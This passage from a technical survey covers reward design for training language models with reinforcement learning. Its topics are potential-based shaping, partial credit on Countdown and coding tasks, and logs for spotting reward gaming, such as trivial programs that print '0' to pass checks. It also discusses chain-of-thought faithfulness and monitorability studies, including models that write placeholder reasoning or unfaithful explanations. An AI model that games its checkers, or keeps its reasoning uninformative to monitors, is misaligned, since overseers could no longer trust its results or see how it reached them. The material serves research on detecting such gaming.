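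During training, the prompt gave the model advice on common Fortran mistakes. Such advice is a safer way to get the first few successes than rewarding programs just for running, because the model gets no reward for following it unless the program works.

### Potential-based shaping

A theorem from classical reinforcement learning describes a kind of partial credit that can't change which behaviour is best. The developer defines a potential Φ, a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. Moving from state *s* to state *s′* then earns the extra reward

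$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards, usually 1 for language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that extra rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of extra reward can change it, unless the developer knows more about the task.

The formula works because it subtracts credit when the agent loses progress. In a well-known example without this subtraction, an agent rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward on every lap. With a potential, riding away from the goal subtracts exactly as much reward as riding back adds. Ng and colleagues trace several such failures to extra rewards that don't come from a potential.

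In Countdown, the potential can be 1 while the target is still within reach of the remaining numbers and 0 once it is not. It must also be 0 when the program ends. With the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10, the rewards for each line, including 1 for a correct answer, are:

| Program | Line 1 | Line 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a = 2 + 3`, then `answer = a + 5` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `a = 2 + 3`, then `answer = a * 5` | 0 | −1 | −1 |
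| `a = 5 * 3`, then `answer = a - 2` | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The penalty falls on the faulty line, but each rollout's total reward is the outcome reward minus 1. When γ is 1, the potentials between the start and the end cancel, and every rollout for the same problem starts from the same state.

Potential-based shaping has no effect if training uses only one score per program, because the advantages are the same as with the outcome reward and a group of wrong programs still ties. It can help only when training gives credit to individual steps. The usual partial credit in Countdown is not potential-based, since a legal program keeps its 0.50 even if its final answer is wrong.

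In algorithms that estimate how valuable each action is, potential-based shaping helps because it leads to the same updates as starting those estimates at the values of the potential (Wiewiora, 2011). GRPO and leave-one-out training keep no such estimates, so there is nothing for the potential to initialise.

The guarantee also doesn't help choose a useful potential, and few tasks let you search for solutions as Countdown does. Shaping is common in robotics, but *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful systems there have used simpler extra rewards without the guarantee.

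### Where partial credit helped

Partial credit is most useful when the model can hardly write a working program at all. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs for robots. The reward combined checks of syntax and code style with feedback from a simulator, plus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Where a check identified the code responsible, the score went to those tokens. The results on 80 test tasks were:

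| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Python error | 77 | 11 |
| Impossible in the simulator | 3 | 28 |
| Ran but did not complete the task | 0 | 27 |
| Solved | 0 | 14 |

An outcome reward provides very little training signal when a model solves none of 80 tasks, and this training produced 14 solutions. It also produced almost twice as many programs that ran without completing the task, as expected from a reward that mainly encourages programs to run. No run used an outcome reward for comparison, and the Fortran result suggests that one might have worked too.

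Xu and colleagues do include that comparison. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, with and without checks such as whether the evidence the model cites matches its source. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 57.73% with the outcome reward alone to 60.18% with the checks added, and with PPO it rose from 55.10% to 57.60%. The test set has 7,405 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a gain of about 2.5 points, although variation between training runs could.

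Another of their experiments shows why the outcome reward is still needed. When they rewarded the model only for its evidence, which they checked against human annotations, accuracy was 47.27%, barely above the untrained model's 46.78%. Adding the outcome reward raised accuracy to 61.40%.

Their reward often broke the rule that correct answers must outscore wrong ones. After the first 50 updates, they drew the weight *w* on the final answer at random between 0 and 1 for each group, and gave the checks a weight of 1 − *w*. When *w* is below 0.5, a wrong answer that passes every check outscores a correct answer that passes none, so this was possible in about half the groups. The training still helped. The rule is therefore neither sufficient to prevent gaming nor necessary for a useful reward. How easily a model can pass the checks without doing the task probably matters more. A program can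 pass a check for running without errors just by printing "0", but a check for citing the right evidence is harder to game because no fixed answer is right for every question.

### Warning signs to log

The average reward is a poor alarm because it rises whether the model is learning the task or gaming the checks. A training log should also record:

- **Each part of the reward next to the rate of full success.** In the Lua runs, partial credit pulled ahead while training was still under way.
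- **The share of programs at each score.** In Countdown, safe answers would collect at 0.50. A large share there is not proof of gaming, but a share that grows while full success stalls is a reason to read the programs.
- **The success rate on each problem.** Gaming is likely where success falls while the average reward rises.
- **The number of different programs in each group.** Repetition can also come from the ordinary loss of diversity in reinforcement learning, so it is a reason to look closer, not a diagnosis.
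- **Whether the output changes with the input.** Where a task has several test inputs with different right answers, a program that prints the same thing for all of them should earn no partial credit.
- **Checks that improve suddenly and then get worse.** The compile rate did this in the code-repair study.
- **Accuracy on new problems, counting only full success.** The log should include this at regular intervals during training, using the same scoring for every reward under comparison.

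It also helps to score a few trivial programs before training, such as one that prints "0" or one that adds up all the numbers in the problem. If a trivial program earns more on average than the starting model, the developer should change the reward before training. After training, the developer should compare the model's average score with the trivial program's on problems the model never solves.

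Faults in the testing system can look like failures by the model and distort all these figures. Li and colleagues exclude a rollout from training if, for example, its test environment never started. Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues instead give such a rollout the average score of the valid rollouts in its group, which makes its advantage zero. To guard against false passes, they also have the test harness end its record of results with a random code that is new for each run, and they treat a passing result without the expected record as a system error. The Countdown checker needs this protection less because its language is so restricted.

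## What the checks reveal about a model's reasoning

Logging each check separately helps expose reward gaming and is why people call a decomposed reward interpretable. How much an engineer learns from the log depends on which checks the programs fail. After training, 99.6% of the Countdown model's programs had valid answer tags, parsed and ran; 93.0% also used the numbers legally; and 61.3% also hit the target. Because the checks are nested, the differences between these rates give the share of programs that failed at each check.

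### Where the Countdown programs failed

| First failed check | Share of all programs | Share of failures | Share of lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format, parsing or running | 0.4% | 1% | 2% |
| Legal numbers | 6.6% | 17% | 22% |
| Target | 31.7% | 82% | 76% |

The average program lost about 0.21 of the possible reward. About 93% of that loss came from the target check, which programs with illegal numbers also fail. Breaking the loss down by check adds little information for most failures. In 82% of them, the engineer learns that the program was legal but its value was wrong. An outcome reward would already have shown that the answer was wrong, and nearly all the programs were legal anyway.

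The breakdown is more useful early in training. The program run started from a model that had learned only free-form solutions, so a persistently low parsing rate would have suggested a problem with the prompt or the warm start.

A developer can run all five checks and record the results, but reward only correctness during training. The checks' diagnostic value is therefore a reason to log them, but not to give partial credit. The log can also include checks that would be too slow or too easy to game as rewards.

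Two such checks would help with Countdown. The evaluator already counts the numbers used to compute each value, so comparing those counts with the given numbers shows whether a program left a number out, repeated one or invented one. The reachability search can find the mistake in a legal program. Given 83, 78, 1 and 39 and the target 82, the model wrote `a = (83 - 78) + 39 - 1`, which gives 43. After 83 − 78 = 5, no combination of 5, 39 and 1 makes 82, so the first operation was the mistake.

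### Audits when the answer is unknown

In Countdown, users can check the answer itself, so they have little need to diagnose the reasoning. Checks on the reasoning are more useful when there is no answer key. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason in steps that look like Python function calls but don't run. Each step has a name from a restricted list, along with its inputs and outputs. Their main task was medical calculation, where the model reads a patient's notes and applies a formula or a list of scoring rules. Because the steps have names, a short script can test whether the model evaluated every rule it listed.

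| Audit | Traces that failed it | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: one evaluation step per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules: one data-extraction step per rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| Rules: scores added correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas: arithmetic exactly right | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

A hospital could run these audits on new patients because the audits don't require knowing the right answer. But they miss most errors. By these figures, the audit for skipped evaluations flags only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

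The arithmetic audit, by contrast, is too strict. Nearly half the formula traces failed it with no loss of accuracy, probably because the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance while the audit requires exact equality. Using that audit as a reward would penalise harmless rounding.

Leng and colleagues also built an audit that needs no handwritten rules. It fits a probability model to the sequences of step names and flags unusual ones. On the formula task, 97% of the most typical third of traces were right, compared with 72% of the least typical third. Drawing extra samples for questions with unusual traces did not significantly improve on a single answer per question, perhaps because the model couldn't solve those problems anyway.

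The semi-structured model was about as accurate overall as a free-form model trained the same way. After SFT and reinforcement learning on answers and format, it averaged 59.9% across ten benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for the free-form model. Its lead was larger on the medical tasks, at 7.7 points for formulas and 4.8 for rules. The two models' example solutions came partly from different sources, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

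An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it can't detect flaws in the reasoning. In one example, the reasoning uses the wrong measurement for one rule, skips another rule and fails to check the units for a third, yet still reaches the right answer. Training on the outcome would reinforce all three flaws.

### Does the model use what it writes?

These audits examine the text of the reasoning, but they don't show whether the model relied on it to produce its answer. If the model didn't, the reasoning can't explain the answer, so it isn't "interpretable" in the other sense. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how training on an outcome reward changes free-form reasoning.

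Their first measure is the causal importance of reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after *k* tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. For reasoning of *T* tokens, the score is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means that the model was about as likely to give its answer before reasoning as afterwards.

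The other measure, the sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether a reader could follow the text. Researchers remove the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a second language model, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the second model reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can still score 1.

When the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B was trained with GRPO on each of 40 reasoning tasks, causal importance fell in 19 tasks and sufficiency in 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 in 18 tasks. In one extreme case, a Llama model trained on the number puzzle futoshiki wrote only "reasoning process here", placeholder text from its prompt.

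The likely explanation is that the model didn't need to reason to learn these tasks. Yu and colleagues also trained it to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, direct answers were about as accurate as answers with reasoning. Where either measure was high, training with reasoning gave an 18-point advantage.

Causal importance rose on Countdown, among other tasks. On the hardest MATH problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that training on verifiable rewards is enough to align reasoning. The results across the 40 tasks suggest that this depends on whether the model needs the reasoning to succeed.

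#### Two remedies

One remedy is a small amount of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues tried this on eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended near zero, fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's reasoning with the final answers removed. Causal importance ended at about 0.05 without this step and about 0.4 with 64 examples. Sufficiency ended below 0.1 without it and at about 0.65 with 64 examples. Accuracy rose from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% in the runs with more examples.

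Another remedy is to add one of the measures to the reward. Adding either measure with a weight of 1 generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained in tests with a stricter version that removes such restatements.

Neither measure is strictly a checker, because causal importance depends on the model's own probabilities and sufficiency depends on a second language model. Causal importance also depends on how late the model settles on its answer. If the model settles halfway through its reasoning and spends the other half checking, its score is about half what it would be without the checking. Rewarding causal importance could therefore discourage useful checking.

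### What running a program guarantees

A constrained program largely meets both requirements by construction, because the answer comes only from the program and a reader can reproduce it without the question.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to write an intermediate structure, such as a grading checklist or a record of a program's variables, and then give the answer that follows from it by a fixed rule. They then changed an entry in the structure and asked for the answer again. On three of four benchmarks, the share of answers that matched the structure before the edit was about 18 to 23 percentage points higher than the share that matched it both before and after.

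The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did worst on code. Its predicted output matched its own record of the variables in 74% of cases, but matched both before and after the edit in only 16%, perhaps because the model could work out the output directly from the code. Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, which makes it harder to correct a model by fixing its notes. Most of the problem disappeared when an external tool calculated the answer from the structure, because an interpreter runs the edited lines rather than going back to the original question.

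This guarantee covers how the program produces the answer, but not how the model produced the program. In a word problem, the program at least contains steps between the question and the final number. In Countdown, the answer is itself an expression, which a free-form solution must also end with, so the program format keeps the answer and removes the reasoning that came before it.

### What one-line programs hide

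The Countdown model's one-line programs, such as `a = (44 + 19) + 35`, leave even less to read than the prompt's format of one operation per line. The free-form model wrote out the dead ends it tried before it found a solution. The program model chooses its operations inside the network, where a reader can't see the process.

A one-line program is therefore more like the direct answers in Yu and colleagues' experiments than the reasoned ones. Free-form reasoning on Countdown had become more causally important with training, so the program format may have removed reasoning that the model was using. This is a conjecture, because Yu and colleagues' model was six times as large and the Countdown experimenters did not measure causal importance.

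A single line is well suited to checking an answer because it is short and exact and contains no misleading prose. The free-form search contained several wrong calculations, which an outcome reward can't penalise individually. But an overseer can learn almost nothing from the single line about whether the model searched, guessed or recalled a familiar pattern. This loss of information is harmless in Countdown because the checker is reliable. In a task with a flawed checker, the record of the search might be the only sign that the model was exploiting the flaw.

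In monitoring, a person or a second model reads a model's reasoning to predict something about its output, such as whether the output breaks a rule. According to *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), this can work only if the reasoning contains information about the output that the prompt doesn't. That means the conditional mutual information $I(Z; O \mid X)$ must be above zero, where *X* is the prompt, *Z* the reasoning and *O* the output. If a model writes only a one-line Countdown program and we count that program as the output, there is no reasoning to monitor.

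Merely shortening the reasoning has a milder effect. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a penalty for long reasoning. A second language model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. On a set of hard science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. Longer reasoning also tended to score higher on both measures in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

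Anwar and colleagues then rewarded the model for reasoning that was informative about its output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to the output of rollout *i* after the reasoning of rollout *k*. With *n* rollouts for the same problem and an output of $L_i$ tokens, the reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in})/n}.$$

The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning of a typical rollout for the same problem. It was applied mainly to the least informative rollouts, and the model's outputs for a given piece of reasoning were limited in how far they could change. This recovered 56% of the lost rating and kept 80% of the token savings, so reasoning can be fairly short and still useful to a monitor.

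A Countdown developer could let the model reason freely, have it write a program at the end, and use this reward to connect the two. The developer would regain a record of the search and keep an answer that the checker can run. The connection would still need testing, because Mellgren and colleagues' most accurate Prolog model did nearly all its reasoning in prose and used the program only for the last calculation.

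Training a model's explanations to agree with program checks doesn't guarantee that the explanations are true. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained a model so that the check results could be predicted from its internal representation of the explanation. They report 98.6% coupling between the results and the representation in a coding task, yet the explanations described unrelated algorithms.

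### Tests to run on a trained model

The simplest test is to change a line and run the program again. In the program `a = 2 + 3`, `answer = a + 5`, changing the first line to `a = 2 + 4` should raise the result from 10 to 11. If the result stays the same, the line doesn't affect the answer. This test finds unused steps and hard-coded answers, but it checks only the program.

A developer can test whether the model's continuation depends on the earlier lines by changing a line, deleting everything after it, and letting the model finish. For the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10, the developer could replace `a = 2 + 3` with `a = 3 + 5`. The correct continuation is then `answer = a + 2`. A model still following its original solution might write `answer = a + 5`, which gives 13 and uses the 5 twice. The reachability search can select edits that still allow the target to be reached, and the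 ordinary checker can score the continuation. If the program is only one line, the developer can cut it partway through the expression.

Some edits, such as writing `3 + 2` for `2 + 3` or renaming a variable, don't alter the result of a calculation and should not disrupt the model. If they disrupt it as often as edits that do alter the result, the model is probably reacting to unfamiliar text rather than to the changed calculation.

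Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, use the same ingredients on arithmetic problems: an edit to one step, a program that replays the later steps to find the new right answer, and harmless edits for comparison. They warn against testing only the problems that the model originally got right. Let *C* be 1 if the original answer was right and *A* be 1 if the answer changes as it should after the edit. Testing only correct answers shifts the score by

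$$\Delta = \frac{E[AC]}{E[C]} - E[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}.$$

All four model deployments tested followed edits more often on problems they got right than on problems they got wrong. For GLM-5.3, the gap was 7.4 points on 1,000 problems. Differences in the number of editable operations accounted for 43% of that gap.

In Countdown the effect could be larger. If the program model followed the edit on 80% of the problems it got right and 50% of the others, its true score would be about 68%, but a test limited to correct programs would give 80%. This bias is avoidable because the checker can score the continuation whether or not the original program was right. Most free-form reasoning has no reference answer after an edit, so programs have a clear advantage here.

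### Translating free-form reasoning for diagnosis

A developer can also leave the reasoning in ordinary language and translate it into a checkable form afterwards. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates each step into Prolog, then checks whether the facts and constraints so far are consistent and whether the step's claim φ follows from the facts and constraints *P* before it. The claim follows if *P* and "not φ" can't both be true. If they can, the solver returns a counterexample. For instance, a step from *x*² = 9 to *x* = 3 would fail, with *x* = −3 as the counterexample. This shows where the reasoning failed and why, which is more than the Countdown checks show about a legal program with the wrong value.

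The translation can introduce errors, so the system makes two independent translations and compares them. If they disagree, or if an apparent error disappears when the text is reworded without changing its meaning, the system attributes the problem to the translation. Before these corrections, 20.1% of cases had translation errors and another 5.5% failed to run. After three rounds, translation errors were close to zero and less than 1% of cases failed to run.

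Cui and colleagues tested the system on 240 hand-checked examples, 30 from each of eight datasets. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 70.7. Answer matching, a language-model judge and a reward model all scored lower, but many of the system's verdicts were still wrong. The system also helped models repair their reasoning faster than the other methods did.

SymDiag calls reasoning "faithful" if the final answer is right and it finds no defect in the steps. A model could reach its answer in some other way, write a valid argument afterwards and still pass. SymDiag therefore tests whether the reasoning is sound, and the editing tests are still needed to find out whether the model used it.

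### Keeping the program outside the model

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) puts the readable part outside the base model. Its method, PLVR, learns one program for a whole class of tasks, rather than having the model write a new program for each problem, and leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

The program arranges ten kinds of component in layers. For example, one component splits a request into smaller tasks, and another chooses which function to call. Each component has declared input and output types and a contract that its output must satisfy, so a broken contract shows which component failed. An engineer can also inspect the data between any two layers.

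PLVR builds the program backwards from the required output. The declared types determine what each layer needs from the one before it, and the search keeps the candidates that come closest to the right answers. To test the search, Bhat replaced this scoring with random choices among programs whose types fit, using the same budget. The median program's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 17.5%, while the best program's fell from 81.6% to 76.6%. The experiment shows that the guided search finds good programs more reliably, but not that a readable program works better than changing a model's weights.

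Bhat compared PLVR with published models trained with reinforcement learning, and PLVR beat them by an average of 27.8 points on coding and customer-service tasks. Bhat did not compare PLVR with SFT or make any claim about SFT. Bhat, the study's sole author, works at the company CoreThink AI.

Much of the system is also harder to read than its layout suggests. Six of the ten components contain a fine-tuned language model, with 3 to 27 billion parameters. In the learned program that the paper prints, the component that writes code uses the largest of these models. This may explain why, with PLVR, four of the five base models scored between 82.5% and 85.0% on a coding benchmark, although they scored between 28.7% and 67.9% on their own.

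An engineer can see that the program called this component and confirm that the resulting code parses and type-checks. Bhat notes that for outputs that require judgment, the contracts can detect some errors but can't prove an output correct. The engineer can't see how the component arrived at its code, just as we can't see how the Countdown model chose its single line.
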